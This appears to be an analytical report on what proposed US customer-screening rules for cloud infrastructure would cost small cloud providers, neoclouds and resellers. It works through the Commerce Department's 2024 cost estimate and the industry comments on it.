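# What Customer Screening Costs Small Cloud Providers, Neoclouds and Resellers

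## Cloud providers of different sizes and the parts of a screening program

Customer screening is how a cloud company finds out who is renting its computers and who owns or controls that customer, and decides whether to take the business. Banks call the same process know your customer (KYC). Governments want cloud companies to screen customers because hackers rent servers, use them for an attack and move to another provider before investigators catch up, and because a firm that may not buy advanced AI chips can often rent them instead. The service in question is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which the provider rents out processing, storage or networks and the customer runs its own software on them.

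A provider spends money on screening before it checks any customers. Someone has to read the rule, write the procedures and set up record storage, and this work is about the same for a firm with fifty customers as for one with fifty thousand. How much this burdens a small provider depends on what it sells and on which parts of the work grow with the number of customers.

As of December 2026, the general US duty to screen cloud customers is only a proposal, the Department of Commerce's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). AGORA, an archive of AI law, lists it as not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. A June 2026 bill, described in IANS's *Cloud bill targets China AI loophole* (2026), would let providers report suspected misuse voluntarily. An export rule has been in force since November 19, 2026. According to Morrison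 Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a company needs a license to supply advanced chips if it knows they will go into a data center that provides large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo.

### Hyperscalers, neoclouds and resellers

Hyperscalers are the few very large general cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. They run their own data centers, pay for new ones largely from their own balance sheets, and sell to almost anybody, from students to multinational banks. The Department of Commerce judged that four large providers dominate the IaaS market. Most hyperscaler accounts are self-service, meaning that a customer fills in a web form and starts using the machines without speaking to anyone. Companies that commented on an earlier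 version of the Department's plan reported no uniform set of sign-up data across the industry, though providers normally ask for an email address and a means of payment, which give them little basis for identifying a customer.

Neoclouds are newer companies that mainly rent out GPUs, the chips on which most AI models run. They often don't own the sites they operate from. Measured AI's *Neoclouds* describes an arrangement in which a landlord, frequently a former bitcoin miner, owns the site and its power connection, the neocloud holds the lease, and the customers' contracts guarantee the rent. Those contracts are typically "take-or-pay", meaning the customer owes the agreed price whether or not it uses the chips.

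GPU cloud providers vary widely in size. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, counts 209 providers in the market and has reviewed 84 of them. In the second quarter of 2026, CoreWeave took in $2.58 billion and Nebius $582 million, according to gmagazine. *Why 20% of Neoclouds Won’t Survive The AI Boom* (Burch and Margulies, 2026) reports that CoreWeave also holds a single seven-year contract worth $35 billion. At the other end of the range, it describes newcomers with less than one megawatt of equipment and entrants from unrelated trades, including the shoemaker Allbirds and a whiskey importer. There are few midsized firms. Knowing that a company is a neocloud is therefore little help in judging whether it can afford a compliance department.

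Neoclouds also sell in two ways. According to the software vendor Saturn Cloud, a customer can typically sign up, add a payment method and be running GPUs within minutes, while discounted reserved capacity requires talking to a salesperson. On large reserved contracts, neoclouds already do a good deal of screening for commercial reasons. Lenders look past the neocloud to its customer's credit, as Burch and Margulies explain, so the neocloud has to know that customer well enough to satisfy a credit committee. A credit check establishes whether the customer can pay, not who controls it, but much of the paperwork is the same for both. The smallest neoclouds benefit least from this existing screening, because creditworthy customers go to the large providers, and young companies with short histories pay higher rates to the small ones that will take them. Short histories probably make identity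 checks slower too.

A reseller buys computing capacity from another provider and sells it on. It may own no hardware, and it earns the difference between the price it pays and the price it charges. Small hosts, which are close to resellers in scale, run a modest number of servers and rent them out by the month. Nobody seems to know how many such firms there are. The nearest figure the Department of Commerce could find was for telecommunications resellers, about 99 percent of which have fewer than 500 employees, and the department had no data on how many of them sell cloud services. Blocks & Files' *CoreWeave tops new GPU cloud rankings from SemiAnalysis* describes a SemiAnalysis market map that also includes brokers, platforms and aggregators.

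The reseller is sometimes the larger company. Some large neoclouds rent GPUs from small newcomers and sell them under their own brand. The large firm then holds the contract with the user, and the small firm has no direct dealings with the user. Because the Department defined the customer as whoever contracts with the provider, the duty to check the user would fall on the large firm.

### One customer, step by step

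Suppose a robotics company in Singapore wants to rent 64 GPUs for three months from a small American neocloud. Its founder owns 40 percent, a holding company owns 35 percent, and many small investors own the rest. If the neocloud followed the 2024 proposal, it would run the following checks.

**Collecting details (mainly a fixed cost).** The neocloud asks for the customer's name, address, means of payment, email address and telephone number, and where it will use the service. It also logs the IP addresses the customer connects from. The Department left out national identification numbers because it considered them too burdensome. Once the neocloud has built the form and the log, each additional customer costs it almost nothing. American customers must also go through this step, because the provider can exempt a customer from further screening only after establishing that the customer and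 all its owners are US persons.

**Verifying identity (mainly per-customer).** The neocloud must then form a reasonable belief that it knows each foreign customer's true identity. It can inspect documents, use other methods such as checking a commercial database, or combine the two. It chooses these methods once, but has to repeat the checks, such as reading a Singaporean company registration, for every applicant.

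**Finding the beneficial owners (mainly per-customer).** A beneficial owner is a person who ultimately owns or controls the customer. The Department's definition covers anyone who owns at least 25 percent of the customer or has "substantial control" at any percentage. The founder qualifies. The holding company is harder to assess because a beneficial owner must be a human being. If two sisters own it equally, each indirectly owns 17.5 percent of the robotics company, which is below the threshold, so the neocloud must decide whether either of them exercises substantial control. The Department asked the public what that phrase should mean. The time needed varies more for this step than for any other. It takes a minute for a sole trader but can take days for a chain of holding companies in several countries.

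**Checking lists (mainly fixed).** The neocloud compares the names with government lists of known malicious cyber actors. Software does this cheaply, but when a common surname produces a match, someone has to work out whether the two are the same person.

**Judging risk (mainly per-customer).** In the customer risk assessment, a provider that has completed identification decides whether to serve the customer and under what conditions. The 2024 proposal keeps this decision fairly narrow. A provider that could not verify a customer's identity would follow its own written procedures and refuse the account, allow restricted use under closer monitoring while it kept trying, or close the account. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that providers also verify certain customer activities and cut off customers who break the rules. It argues that billing records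 and basic usage data, which providers mostly have already, could probably show whether a customer is training a large model and how much computing power it has used. More detailed questions, such as what data went into the training, would require access to the customer's own code and data. Each additional check adds work for senior staff on every customer.

**Keeping records (mainly fixed).** The neocloud records what information it collected, how it verified that information and how it resolved any discrepancy. It keeps these records for two years after the account is closed or last used by the customer, and has to prevent employees who don't need them from seeing them. The main expense is building the secure storage.

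**Later reviews (per-customer cost for accounts, fixed cost for the program).** The customer must report new beneficial owners, and the neocloud must recheck the customer's information from time to time. The neocloud must also update its customer identification program (CIP), the written procedures for all these steps, at least once a year and certify to the Department that it has done so.

How often a provider repeats its checks can matter as much as what they cover, and banking regulators have begun to require less repetition. In November 2026 FinCEN, the US Treasury's financial crimes agency, proposed changes that partly concern how often banks collect ownership information, according to WilmerHale's *FinCEN Proposes Revisions to Beneficial Owner Information Collection* (2026). EconoTimes' *US Treasury proposes changes to customer due diligence rules* (2026) reports that the proposal would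 write into regulation relief FinCEN had already granted, so that banks don't have to repeat their checks on a company's owners when an existing customer opens another account.

### What the steps add up to

The yearly cost of a screening program can be written as

C = F + vN

where F is the fixed cost, the part that does not depend on the number of customers; v is the per-customer cost, the cost of checking one more; and N is the number of customers checked. One-time expenses, such as writing the first version of the program, enter F spread over several years. The burden on the firm is C/R, the cost as a share of its revenue R. Dividing both parts of the cost by revenue gives

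C/R = F/R + v/(R/N)

F/R shrinks as the firm grows. The other term, v/(R/N), depends on how much the average customer spends (R/N), not on the firm's size.

In an invented example, a screening program has a fixed cost of $100,000 a year and a cost of $50 per customer. The $50 covers 20 minutes of staff time at $150 an hour, and the Department of Commerce assumed that identifying and verifying a customer and recording the result takes 20 minutes on average.

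| Provider | Revenue (R) | Customers (N) | vN | Total cost (C) | C/R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small GPU cloud | $5 million | 200 | $10,000 | $110,000 | 2.2% |
| Large GPU cloud | $5 billion | 200,000 | $10 million | $10.1 million | 0.2% |
| Small host of cheap servers | $5 million | 20,000 | $1 million | $1.1 million | 22% |

The average customer of either GPU cloud spends $25,000 a year, so per-customer checks cost each firm 0.2 percent of revenue. Their screening costs differ as a share of revenue only because of F, which is 2 percent of revenue for the small firm and negligible for the large one. The host of cheap servers earns only $250 a year from each customer, so a $50 check costs a fifth of that revenue. A large provider selling equally cheap servers would spend the same share if it checked customers by hand.

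The large GPU cloud would automate its checks, though. If verification software costs $200,000 a year and cuts the cost per customer from $50 to $5, it pays for itself above roughly 4,400 customers. Buying it lowers the large GPU cloud's total cost to $1.3 million, but the small GPU cloud, with 200 customers, has no reason to buy it. Large firms can therefore replace per-customer costs with fixed costs, which they are best placed to bear, and this widens the gap in cost per customer between them and small firms. A vendor that charged per check would narrow that gap.

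The formula can understate the burden on both hyperscalers and resellers. F varies between firms because the Department wanted each program to suit the provider's size and products, and a hyperscaler with hundreds of services and many foreign resellers would write a much longer program. Revenue is also a poor measure for a reseller, which may pass most of it to the provider upstream. If a reseller takes in $5 million and pays $4.5 million of it to that provider, a screening cost of $110,000 is 2.2 percent of its revenue but 22 percent of the $500,000 it has left for everything else.

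Heim and colleagues expected their oversight scheme to have only a limited effect on competition. That was reasonable, because the scheme would reach only providers able to support large-scale AI and customers with workloads costing tens of millions of dollars or more. When R and R/N are that large, F/R and v/(R/N) are close to zero. Their expectation does not carry over to the 2024 proposal, which would cover IaaS products in general, including free trials. The Department refused to exempt small firms, arguing that attackers could use them to get at everyone else.

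### When several providers check the same customer

The robotics company may well also rent storage from a hyperscaler and a few extra GPUs through a reseller. Three firms then ask for the same documents, trace the same holding company and reach separate conclusions. This duplicated assessment follows from provider-side assessment, in which each provider judges its own customers. Each of the three firms pays v to screen the same customer, and every firm in the industry pays its own fixed cost, F. If all 209 providers in SemiAnalysis's count spent the hypothetical $100,000, fixed costs alone would total about $21 million a year.

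Repeating the same checks at each provider mostly does not improve safety, because a customer can choose where to apply. If a malicious applicant has a 10 percent chance of getting past any one provider, and applies to ten providers that judge independently, the chance that at least one accepts the applicant is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65 percent. Repeated checks do add protection where the same customer has to pass all of them, as when a reseller and its upstream provider both screen the user.

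There are several ways to cut the duplication, and the most modest doesn't require sharing customer information. Under the 2024 proposal, a reseller could, by agreement, adopt the CIP of the provider it buys from. This would save the reseller the part of F that goes to writing a CIP, but it would still have to do every check.

Sharing data means that one provider gives another facts, such as the robotics company's ownership chart or a warning about a suspicious account. The recipient has less to collect but still verifies the facts and makes its own judgment. The Department proposed strict limits on giving customer records to third parties but left providers free to exchange threat information. Sharing checks means that the recipient accepts a result, such as that the registration is genuine or that the founder owns 40 percent. This removes most of v for a customer whom someone else has already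 examined. The recipient still decides whether to serve the customer, so a hyperscaler and a small host could accept the same verified identity and make different decisions.

Sharing the judgment means that a provider accepts someone else's decision on whether to serve a customer. When a public agency makes that decision and providers apply it, the arrangement is government-side assessment. The 2024 proposal contained a limited form of it. After an investigation, the Secretary of Commerce could prohibit or restrict accounts for a particular foreign person, or for persons in a particular foreign jurisdiction, and US providers would have to comply. Providers would still have to pay for identity checks, even when the government had made the decision, because they would need to recognize a barred person who applied under another name.

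## The US government's cost estimate for its 2024 cloud proposal

The Department of Commerce included a cost estimate in its January 2024 proposal, as US agencies must for significant regulations. The estimated cost to the whole industry ranges from $276,633 to $171.7 million a year. The upper figure is about 620 times the lower one, so the range is nearly useless to a small provider for budgeting. The tables behind the estimate are more helpful because they give the hours and hourly wages for each duty, which is enough to calculate the yearly cost to a single firm.

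### Why the range is so wide

The two totals differ mainly in how many firms the Department counted. It based the lower total on 25 core IaaS providers, assuming that they sell everything directly, without American resellers. For the upper total, it added all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the 2020 census data, though it acknowledged that most of them probably don't resell cloud services. Neither number is a count of small cloud companies. SemiAnalysis's count of 209 GPU clouds, some of them foreign, falls between the two.

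The workload per firm changes as well. In the low case each firm opens 100 accounts a year that are subject to the rule and spends few hours on its program, and in the high case it opens 1,000 and spends many. The Department published totals for only two of the four possible combinations. The other two follow from the same tables:

| | Low workload per firm | High workload per firm |
|---|---|---|
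| 25 firms | $277,000 (published) | $1.75 million |
| 1,837 firms | $30.5 million | $171.7 million (published) |

The estimated total varies about a hundredfold with the number of firms assumed and about sixfold with the workload assumed. Most of the published range therefore reflects uncertainty about the size of the industry, which doesn't affect what one firm pays.

The pairing is also close to backwards. The 25 core providers presumably include the four that dominate the market, yet in the low case each firm has only 100 new foreign accounts a year. Since the Department assumed that 20 of the 25 would need to do the work, the total for the entire American industry is an implausible 2,000. In the high case, every telecommunications reseller in the country has 1,000 new accounts and three program updates a year, though nearly all of them are small businesses. If the core providers had the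 high workload and the resellers the low one, the total cost would be roughly $32 million. Neither published bound represents the small cloud company with modest foreign business, which is the firm most likely to find the rule a burden.

### The cost to one firm

The Department calculated every cost in the tables by multiplying hours by an hourly wage. It used two wages, $118 for an operations manager and $157 for a lawyer. Each is the average wage from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, doubled to cover benefits and overhead.

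Three of the seven cost items occur once. Reading and understanding the rule takes a manager 2 hours at $118 an hour and a lawyer 10 hours at $157 an hour, for a total of $1,806. Writing the CIP takes a manager 80 hours, or $9,440. Explaining the rules to foreign resellers and helping them set up their own programs takes a manager 120 hours and a lawyer 10, or $15,730.

The Department spread these one-time costs over ten years at a 7 percent discount rate. It replaced each of them with ten equal yearly payments of the same present value, the first of them due immediately, which amounts to dividing by about 7.52. The $9,440 for writing a CIP becomes $1,256 a year. A 3 percent rate hardly changes the industry totals, because most of the cost recurs every year. (The Department's summary gives $270,672 as its lower total, a figure from the 3 percent table.)

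A firm that bears every duty would pay the following each year:

| Cost item | Hours, low case | Hours, high case | Low cost | High cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning about the rule (once) | 2 manager, 10 lawyer | same | $240 | $240 |
| 2. Developing a CIP (once) | 80 manager | same | $1,256 | $1,256 |
| 3. Implementing the CIP | 33 manager | 330 manager | $3,894 | $38,940 |
| 4. Updating the CIP | 20 manager, 16 lawyer | 80 manager, 24 lawyer, three times | $4,872 | $39,624 |
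| 5. Annual certification | 8 manager, 5 lawyer | 24 manager, 5 lawyer | $1,729 | $3,617 |
| 6. Educating foreign resellers (once) | 120 manager, 10 lawyer | same | $2,093 | $2,093 |
| 7. Processing reports on foreign resellers and AI training | 8 manager, 20 lawyer | 40 manager, 40 lawyer | $4,084 | $11,000 |
| **Total** | | | **$18,168** | **$96,770** |
| **Total without item 3** | | | **$14,274** | **$57,830** |

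Only item 3 depends directly on the number of new accounts. The Department entered its 20-minute average as 0.33 hours, which at $118 an hour comes to $38.94 per account. In the notation used earlier, with N now standing for new accounts, one firm's yearly cost is

C = $14,274 + $38.94 × N in the low case

C = $57,830 + $38.94 × N in the high case

The first formula gives $18,168 for 100 new accounts, and the second gives $96,770 for 1,000. Fixed costs make up 79 percent of the low total and 60 percent of the high one. For a firm with $5 million in revenue, the totals are about 0.4 and 1.9 percent of that revenue. Both fixed costs are well below the $100,000 in the invented example above.

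The formulas also allow a better guess at a small firm's costs. If it opens only 100 foreign accounts but needs the high number of hours for everything else, it pays $57,830 + $3,894 = $61,724 a year, 94 percent of which is fixed. A provider of any size that opens 1,000 accounts and needs only the low number of hours pays $53,214. Depending on the hours, a firm that opens a tenth as many accounts could pay more.

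Updating the CIP accounts for more than two thirds of the fixed cost in the high case. For that case, the Department assumed three updates a year, each taking a manager two weeks. One is the compulsory yearly update, and the other two are for major changes in the business or in the threats it faces. With only the yearly update, the fixed cost drops from $57,830 to $31,414. A small host that has sold the same servers for years could probably manage with one update a year, but a young neocloud that keeps adding sites and products might need more, even if it has few customers.

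Spreading the one-time costs over ten years understates the annual cost for young companies that close sooner. Those costs total $26,976, or $3,589 a year on the Department's method, but a company that closes after two years has paid about $13,500 a year. A new provider also pays early, because the proposal requires it to certify its CIP before it opens an account for any foreign customer. If all seven items fall in the first year, that year's cost is $41,555 in the low case and $120,157 in the high case.

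The Department also estimated the burden in hours, as the Paperwork Reduction Act requires, using midpoints between its low and high cases. A firm would spend 274 hours learning the rule, writing its CIP and running it for a year. Updating and certifying the CIP would take another 91 hours, and the duties concerning foreign resellers and AI training would take 184. The total is 549 hours, a little over a quarter of a full-time employee's year. That would be negligible for a hyperscaler, but at a company with ten employees it is 2.6 percent of total working time, and most of it would fall on whoever manages operations.

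### Costs missing from the tables

The tables include only the cost of staff time. The Department wrote that implementing a customer identification program would involve secure recordkeeping and list checks, but item 3 covers only the 20 minutes per account. The tables have no line for identity-verification vendors or for the engineers who would build the sign-up forms, access logs and protected storage. A hyperscaler probably has many of these systems already. A small host may have to buy them, and most of that cost is fixed.

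The Department allowed ten hours of legal time for reading the rule, but item 2 includes none for writing the program that has to satisfy it. Few companies would write that program without a lawyer, given the penalties. A civil penalty could reach $250,000 per violation, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. Small firms without a lawyer on staff would also have to pay an outside firm's rates, which are likely to exceed $157 an hour.

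Item 3 counts only new accounts, but a provider would also have existing foreign customers to verify. On the certification form, it would have to report how many of them it had not yet verified, what it planned to do about each one and when it would close the account if verification failed. At the Department's rate, a small provider with 500 existing foreign customers would spend about $19,500 verifying them, more than its total yearly cost in the low case. The tables also omit the cost of the later rechecks that the proposal requires and of confirming that American customers are American.

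The 20-minute average may also be too low, because small neoclouds that sell reserved capacity to foreign companies may have to trace many chains of holding companies. If 100 corporate customers took three hours each, item 3 would rise from $3,894 to $35,400 and the low total from $18,168 to $49,674.

Other assumptions raise the estimate. Except in its low case, the Department didn't subtract work that firms had already done, although it believed that many providers already collect the required information. It also assumed that each affected firm would write its own CIP rather than borrow one or obtain an exemption. Software could bring the average time well below 20 minutes, but the tables don't include its price. For small firms, the omitted costs still look larger than the possible savings, because these firms must pay for vendors, engineering and legal advice before they check their first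 customer. i2Coalition (2024), a trade association of internet infrastructure companies, told the Department that the proposal would harm a wide range of companies.

The estimate's figures are also inconsistent in two places. In the low case, about 13 firms spend time learning about the rule, but 20 write a program to comply with it. The Department put the government's own cost at $409,200, for two officials each spending ten hours per notification on 500 notifications at $102.30 an hour, but those factors multiply to $1,023,000. Neither error affects the cost to a single firm, but both suggest that the estimate received little checking.

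The Department did not put a dollar value on the benefits, because it could not say how many attacks use rented cloud servers or how many the rule would stop. In its separate analysis of small businesses, which the Regulatory Flexibility Act requires, the Department described the duties and asked for comments on how many small firms they would apply to, but did not compare the cost with a small firm's revenue.

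### Relief for small providers

A reseller could adopt its upstream provider's CIP and save the $1,256 a year that the Department allowed for writing one, which is 7 percent of the low total. If the upstream provider also did all the updating, the reseller would save a total of $6,128 a year in the low case and $40,880 in the high case. It is unclear how far a reseller could rely on the upstream provider for updates, since every provider must attest each year that it has reviewed its CIP and updated it for changes in its own services.

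Only firms that do nothing but resell can use this option. A small neocloud that owns even a few of its GPUs would have to write its own CIP, although it might be able to copy much of it from a willing larger competitor. A trade association could presumably draft a model CIP for such firms, but the proposal has no provision that would let them simply adopt it.

The second form of relief would exempt providers that run an Abuse of IaaS Products Deterrence Program. Such a provider looks for signs of malicious use instead of verifying every foreign customer. It lists the signs relevant to its services, such as suspicious identity documents or unusual account activity, sets up ways to detect them and decides how to respond. The board or a senior manager must approve the program, and the provider must train staff and keep the program current. The Secretary of Commerce would decide on each application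 after consulting the defense, justice, homeland security and intelligence chiefs, and could revoke the exemption at any time.

The Department did not estimate the cost of a deterrence program, so its claim that providers could choose the less burdensome route is hard to test. Its other figures put the cost of items 2 to 5, which an exempt firm avoids, at $11,751 a year in the low case and $83,437 in the high case. A small provider saves money only if it can run abuse detection, apply for the exemption and file yearly notifications for less than that. Detection systems are mostly a fixed cost, while the savings from the exemption grow with every foreign account. The option therefore suits a hyperscaler with a very large number of accounts and an existing security team much better than a firm with 100 accounts.

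The Department tried to make the exemption attainable for small firms. A provider's program would only have to be appropriate to its size and complexity. In deciding whether to grant an exemption, the Department would consider, among other factors, whether the provider had joined a consortium that shares and analyzes data on malicious activity without exposing customers' private information. The consortium would offer tools and expertise to smaller members. This would be a great help to a firm with no security staff, but someone would first have to set up and fund the consortium.

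The Department listed only two alternatives to its proposal, excluding small firms and issuing no rule. Exclusion would have been the simplest relief for small firms, but the Department rejected it because attackers could use those firms to reach everyone else. This is a sound argument against a complete exclusion, since a public exemption would show attackers which providers to move to, but it doesn't rule out lighter requirements. The Department did not examine options such as certification every two or three years for small providers, or a ready-made program for those with few foreign customers. Either would lower the fixed cost while keeping the identity checks.

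### Where the proposal stands in December 2026

The last formal step on the proposal seems to have been the close of the comment period on April 29, 2024, a date given in Akin Gump's *Industry Files Comments to Proposed Rule on Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* (2024). A tracking site's entry for the proposal lists no effective date and no matching final rule. The November 2026 rule on chips in data centers, which Morrison Foerster describes, amends the export regulations, not the rules the 2024 proposal would change. No American provider currently has to pay the costs in the tables. The Department of Commerce expected to require compliance within one year of publishing any final rule.

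A final rule would probably be narrower than the proposal, because one of the two executive orders behind the proposal has been revoked. Executive Order 13984, of January 2021, told the Department to propose identity checks on foreign customers and let it bar particular foreign users. Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, added requirements that providers report foreign customers who train large AI models and make their foreign resellers run identity checks. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, but left Executive Order 13984 in place.

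The revocation removed the order behind items 6 and 7 in the cost table, but it did not by itself withdraw the proposal or affect the basis for the CIP. The Department might still reach some foreign resellers' customers under Executive Order 13984, which mentions people who sublease cloud services, but it would need to make a new case for this. Without the two items, the yearly cost to one firm falls from $18,168 to $11,991 in the low case and from $96,770 to $83,677 in the high case. The fixed part falls to $8,097 and $44,737. Small providers with no foreign resellers would save little, since they would have paid nothing for item 6 and perhaps nothing for item 7.

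American resellers could be worse off than before, because they would still count as IaaS providers and have to run a CIP, while a foreign company reselling the same American provider's servers might not have to. A foreign customer wanting to avoid an identity check could then buy from the foreign reseller. The Department had already named this as a route that hackers use.

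## What cloud companies said the proposal would cost

The Department of Commerce received 522 comments on its proposal, according to Akin Gump. Many of the trade groups that commented called the rule expensive, and two gave a dollar figure. i2Coalition made the most detailed case for small firms in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024). The coalition's members include cloud providers, data centers, web hosts and domain registrars, and most are small or medium-sized. It wanted the Department to withdraw the proposal.

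### One member's million-dollar estimate

An unnamed member of i2Coalition estimated that a smaller company would need at least a year of dedicated engineering work and more than $1 million just to set up a CIP. The Department had estimated the setup cost at $9,440.

The coalition attributes the gap to current sign-up systems, which collect only the information needed for billing and cannot accept a passport scan or compare it with a live photo of the applicant. A provider would have to hire an identity-verification vendor, connect the vendor's software to its sign-up process and build secure storage for the documents. This work would take engineers away from building products.

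At the Department's rate of $118 an hour, $1 million pays for about four people for a year. That is plausible for a company that has a complicated self-service sign-up and builds much of the system itself. A host with ten employees could not spare four engineers and would more likely buy a finished product or stop taking foreign customers. A small neocloud that sells reserved capacity through a salesperson might not need to rebuild anything, since it could ask for the documents by email.

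The coalition did not give the member's size, its number of customers or a breakdown of the $1 million. The estimate also seems to be based on document and photo checks, although the proposal would let a provider consult a commercial database instead. The coalition was arguing for the proposal to be withdrawn, so it had a reason to pass on a high estimate.

The member's $1 million estimate would matter even if it were much too high, because nearly all of it is a fixed cost. Spread over ten years by the Department's method, it comes to about $133,000 a year. Using that in place of the Department's figure for developing a CIP raises the low estimate for one firm from $18,168 a year to about $150,000, of which 97 percent is fixed. If the member overstated the cost tenfold, the low estimate would still rise by two thirds, to about $30,000 a year.

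### Checking everyone to find the foreign customers

The Department counted only accounts subject to the rule, between 100 and 1,000 new ones per firm each year. i2Coalition objected that a provider cannot know which customers are foreign until it has checked all of them, and risks a fine if it guesses wrong.

Two groups that represent much larger companies made the same objection. CCIA (2024), a technology trade association whose members include major IaaS providers, wrote that firms would have to verify every actual or potential customer. BSA (2024), a software industry group whose members include Microsoft, Oracle and IBM, expected that staff would have to read documents in many languages and search for the owners of every customer, whatever its size or risk.

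The objection greatly affects the estimated cost. Suppose a small host opens 2,000 accounts a year, 100 of them foreign. At the Department's estimate of $38.94 per account, checking only the foreign accounts would cost $3,894, while checking all of them would cost $77,880. Confirming that someone is American might take less than the Department's estimate of 20 minutes, but checking an American company could also involve identifying its owners. i2Coalition reported that providers rarely, if ever, ask about owners now, and that even for listed companies, public information covers only direct shareholders.

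Free services would be affected most, because customers who pay nothing bring in no revenue to cover the cost of screening them. CCIA warned that providers would have to withdraw many of the free security services they now offer, such as protection against attacks that flood a website with traffic. Small businesses and civil society groups use these services. CCIA gave no figure for the loss.

i2Coalition proposed safe harbors, meaning specified steps that would count as compliance. They would be open to providers whose terms let them suspend customers for illegal use. Services sold mainly to individuals and small businesses would be exempt from the CIP. For other services, a provider could treat a customer as American if it signed up from a US internet address, gave a US billing address or simply certified that it was American. It could accept a foreign individual's word about who they are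 unless it had a specific reason for doubt. For a foreign company, two good-faith requests for ownership information around sign-up, repeated annually, would be enough even if the company never answered.

These safe harbors would remove most of the per-customer cost and most of the screening. The coalition itself argued that attackers can easily disguise their location and use stolen identities, which is a reason not to rely on an internet address or a customer's word. The exemption for mass-market services would also cover many of the cheap servers that hackers can rent and abandon. A narrower version, limited to customers with a long payment history or very small accounts, might save much of the money at less risk.

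### Unclear rules

A small firm would first have to find out whether the rule applied to it. The proposal covers services on which a customer can run software that is "not predefined", but it doesn't define that phrase. i2Coalition feared that the rule could reach blog-hosting platforms and cloud storage. The Department's commentary included content delivery networks, which keep copies of web pages close to readers, and proxy services, although customers generally can't run their own programs on these services. By contrast, the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* says the rule appears to cover a comparatively narrow group made up of hyperscalers, certain data center operators and some core internet services.

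The coalition used the definition to challenge the Department's count of affected firms. It argued that the closest category in the official industry classification is computing infrastructure, data processing and web hosting, which had over 17,000 entities in 2021. The Department's highest estimate was 1,837 firms. If all 17,000 paid what the Department estimated for one firm, the total would be between $309 million and $1.65 billion a year. But the category also includes companies that process data for clients without letting them run software, so 17,000 is better treated as an upper limit.

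i2Coalition made a weaker argument about the number of accounts. It pointed to nearly 200 million live websites and said that new accounts could exceed the Department's estimate by many orders of magnitude. The Department's high case implies about 1.8 million new accounts a year. Even if every website in the world opened a new account with an American host each year, the total would be only about 100 times that.

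A covered firm would then have to decide how much checking is enough. The proposal asks for "risk-based" procedures, but in the coalition's view the Department gave no way to tell which procedures suit which level of risk, so a small host with low-risk customers would not get the relief that such a rule should in principle provide. The Department did not say, for example, what evidence would be enough to conclude that a customer buying a trivial amount of computing power is American. A provider might learn that its judgment was wrong only when the Department penalized it.

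The coalition expected providers with money to demand documents from every customer as a precaution, while those without it, mostly small and medium-sized businesses, would operate under constant legal uncertainty. For a company with $5 million in annual revenue, a single $250,000 civil penalty would take 5 percent of that. A hyperscaler can pay lawyers to work out what the rule means and spread their fees over millions of accounts. Clear instructions would therefore help small firms more than large ones, and they would cost the government little.

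Voci (2024), writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby group, asked for requirements that vary with a provider's size, complexity, products and risk. Executive Order 13984 leaves some room for this because the regulations must consider the type of account and how customers open it, and must avoid an undue burden on US providers (Federal Register, 2024).

### What resellers know and their suppliers don't

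A company that sells computing capacity through a reseller may never learn who uses its machines, because the reseller handles sign-up, billing and payment. i2Coalition told the Department that the company often has no commercial reason to collect customers' details. Resellers guard those details closely because a supplier that had them could sell to the customers directly. The coalition warned that the rule could force firms to rewrite their contracts so that each had the data it needed, creating conflicts of interest between them.

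How serious this is depends on whom the owner has to check. The Department defines the customer as whoever contracts with the provider, so an owner dealing with an American reseller could verify the reseller and leave the reseller to verify the users. The coalition read the text more broadly. If that reading is wrong, the Department could clarify this with a sentence in the final rule.

The proposal would require American providers to ensure that each of their foreign resellers runs its own CIP. A provider would have to close a reseller's account if there was evidence that the reseller was not making good-faith efforts to prevent misuse. BSA objected that providers cannot see into a reseller's systems and so cannot judge its efforts. A provider could ask for the reseller's customer records, but the reseller has good reason to refuse. The provider could instead accept the reseller's assurances,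 but these prove little. A large provider can insist on audits in its contracts, but a small one with a few overseas partners has less leverage and might drop those partners.

i2Coalition also asked that when a provider earns an exemption by running an abuse deterrence program, the exemption should cover everyone who resells its products. This would be valuable to small resellers, which would pay nothing for a program that a hyperscaler had already built. It would also tie them more closely to that hyperscaler, since a reseller that moved to an unexempted supplier would have to start checking identities itself.

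### Bank costs as a yardstick

i2Coalition cited a 2022 survey of global banks for the cost of a single check. The survey was by Fenergo, a company that sells compliance software. The banks reported spending $500 to $4,500 on each KYC review and taking 31 to 210 days to finish one. Those costs are 13 to 115 times the Department's figure of $39.

Other figures from the survey suggest that these reviews differ greatly from an ordinary cloud sign-up. Nearly all the banks had between 500 and 3,000 full-time employees working on KYC, and most completed 2,000 to 4,000 reviews a month. If these employees did nothing else, each review would take between 20 and 240 hours of staff time. Global banks also open far more than 4,000 accounts a month, so the reviews presumably concern companies and other complicated clients.

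A cloud provider would not pay such sums for small accounts. The host of cheap servers in the earlier example earns $250 a year from each customer and would turn foreign customers away rather than spend $500 checking each one. Neither the Department nor the coalition estimated the sales it would lose. The bank figures are more relevant to a neocloud signing a long contract with a company owned through several foreign holding companies, but that customer may be spending millions of dollars.

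The other dollar estimate came from SIIA (2024), a trade association for software and information companies. It reported that US banks spent $25 billion on KYC in 2019, about 5.2 percent of their revenue. It applied that percentage to $48.6 billion of US IaaS revenue and got $2.5 billion a year, almost 15 times the Department's upper total.

SIIA assumes that cloud companies would do as much checking per dollar of revenue as banks do. But the $25 billion in spending may include much more than identity checks, because banks also monitor payments and report suspicious ones, and SIIA's source is a page on combating financial crime in general. For a provider with $10 billion in revenue, 5.2 percent is $520 million, enough to pay for 13 million checks at the Department's price.

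SIIA also said the burden would be particularly acute for small and medium-sized firms. That is likely, but SIIA's calculation can't support the claim because it applies the same percentage to every firm.

The estimates give very different results for one small provider with $5 million in revenue:

| Basis of the estimate | Yearly cost | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Commerce, low case | $18,000 | 0.4% |
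| Department of Commerce, high case | $97,000 | 1.9% |
| Low case with $1 million to set up a CIP | $150,000 | 3.0% |
| High case with $1 million to set up a CIP | $229,000 | 4.6% |
| SIIA's banking percentage | $260,000 | 5.2% |

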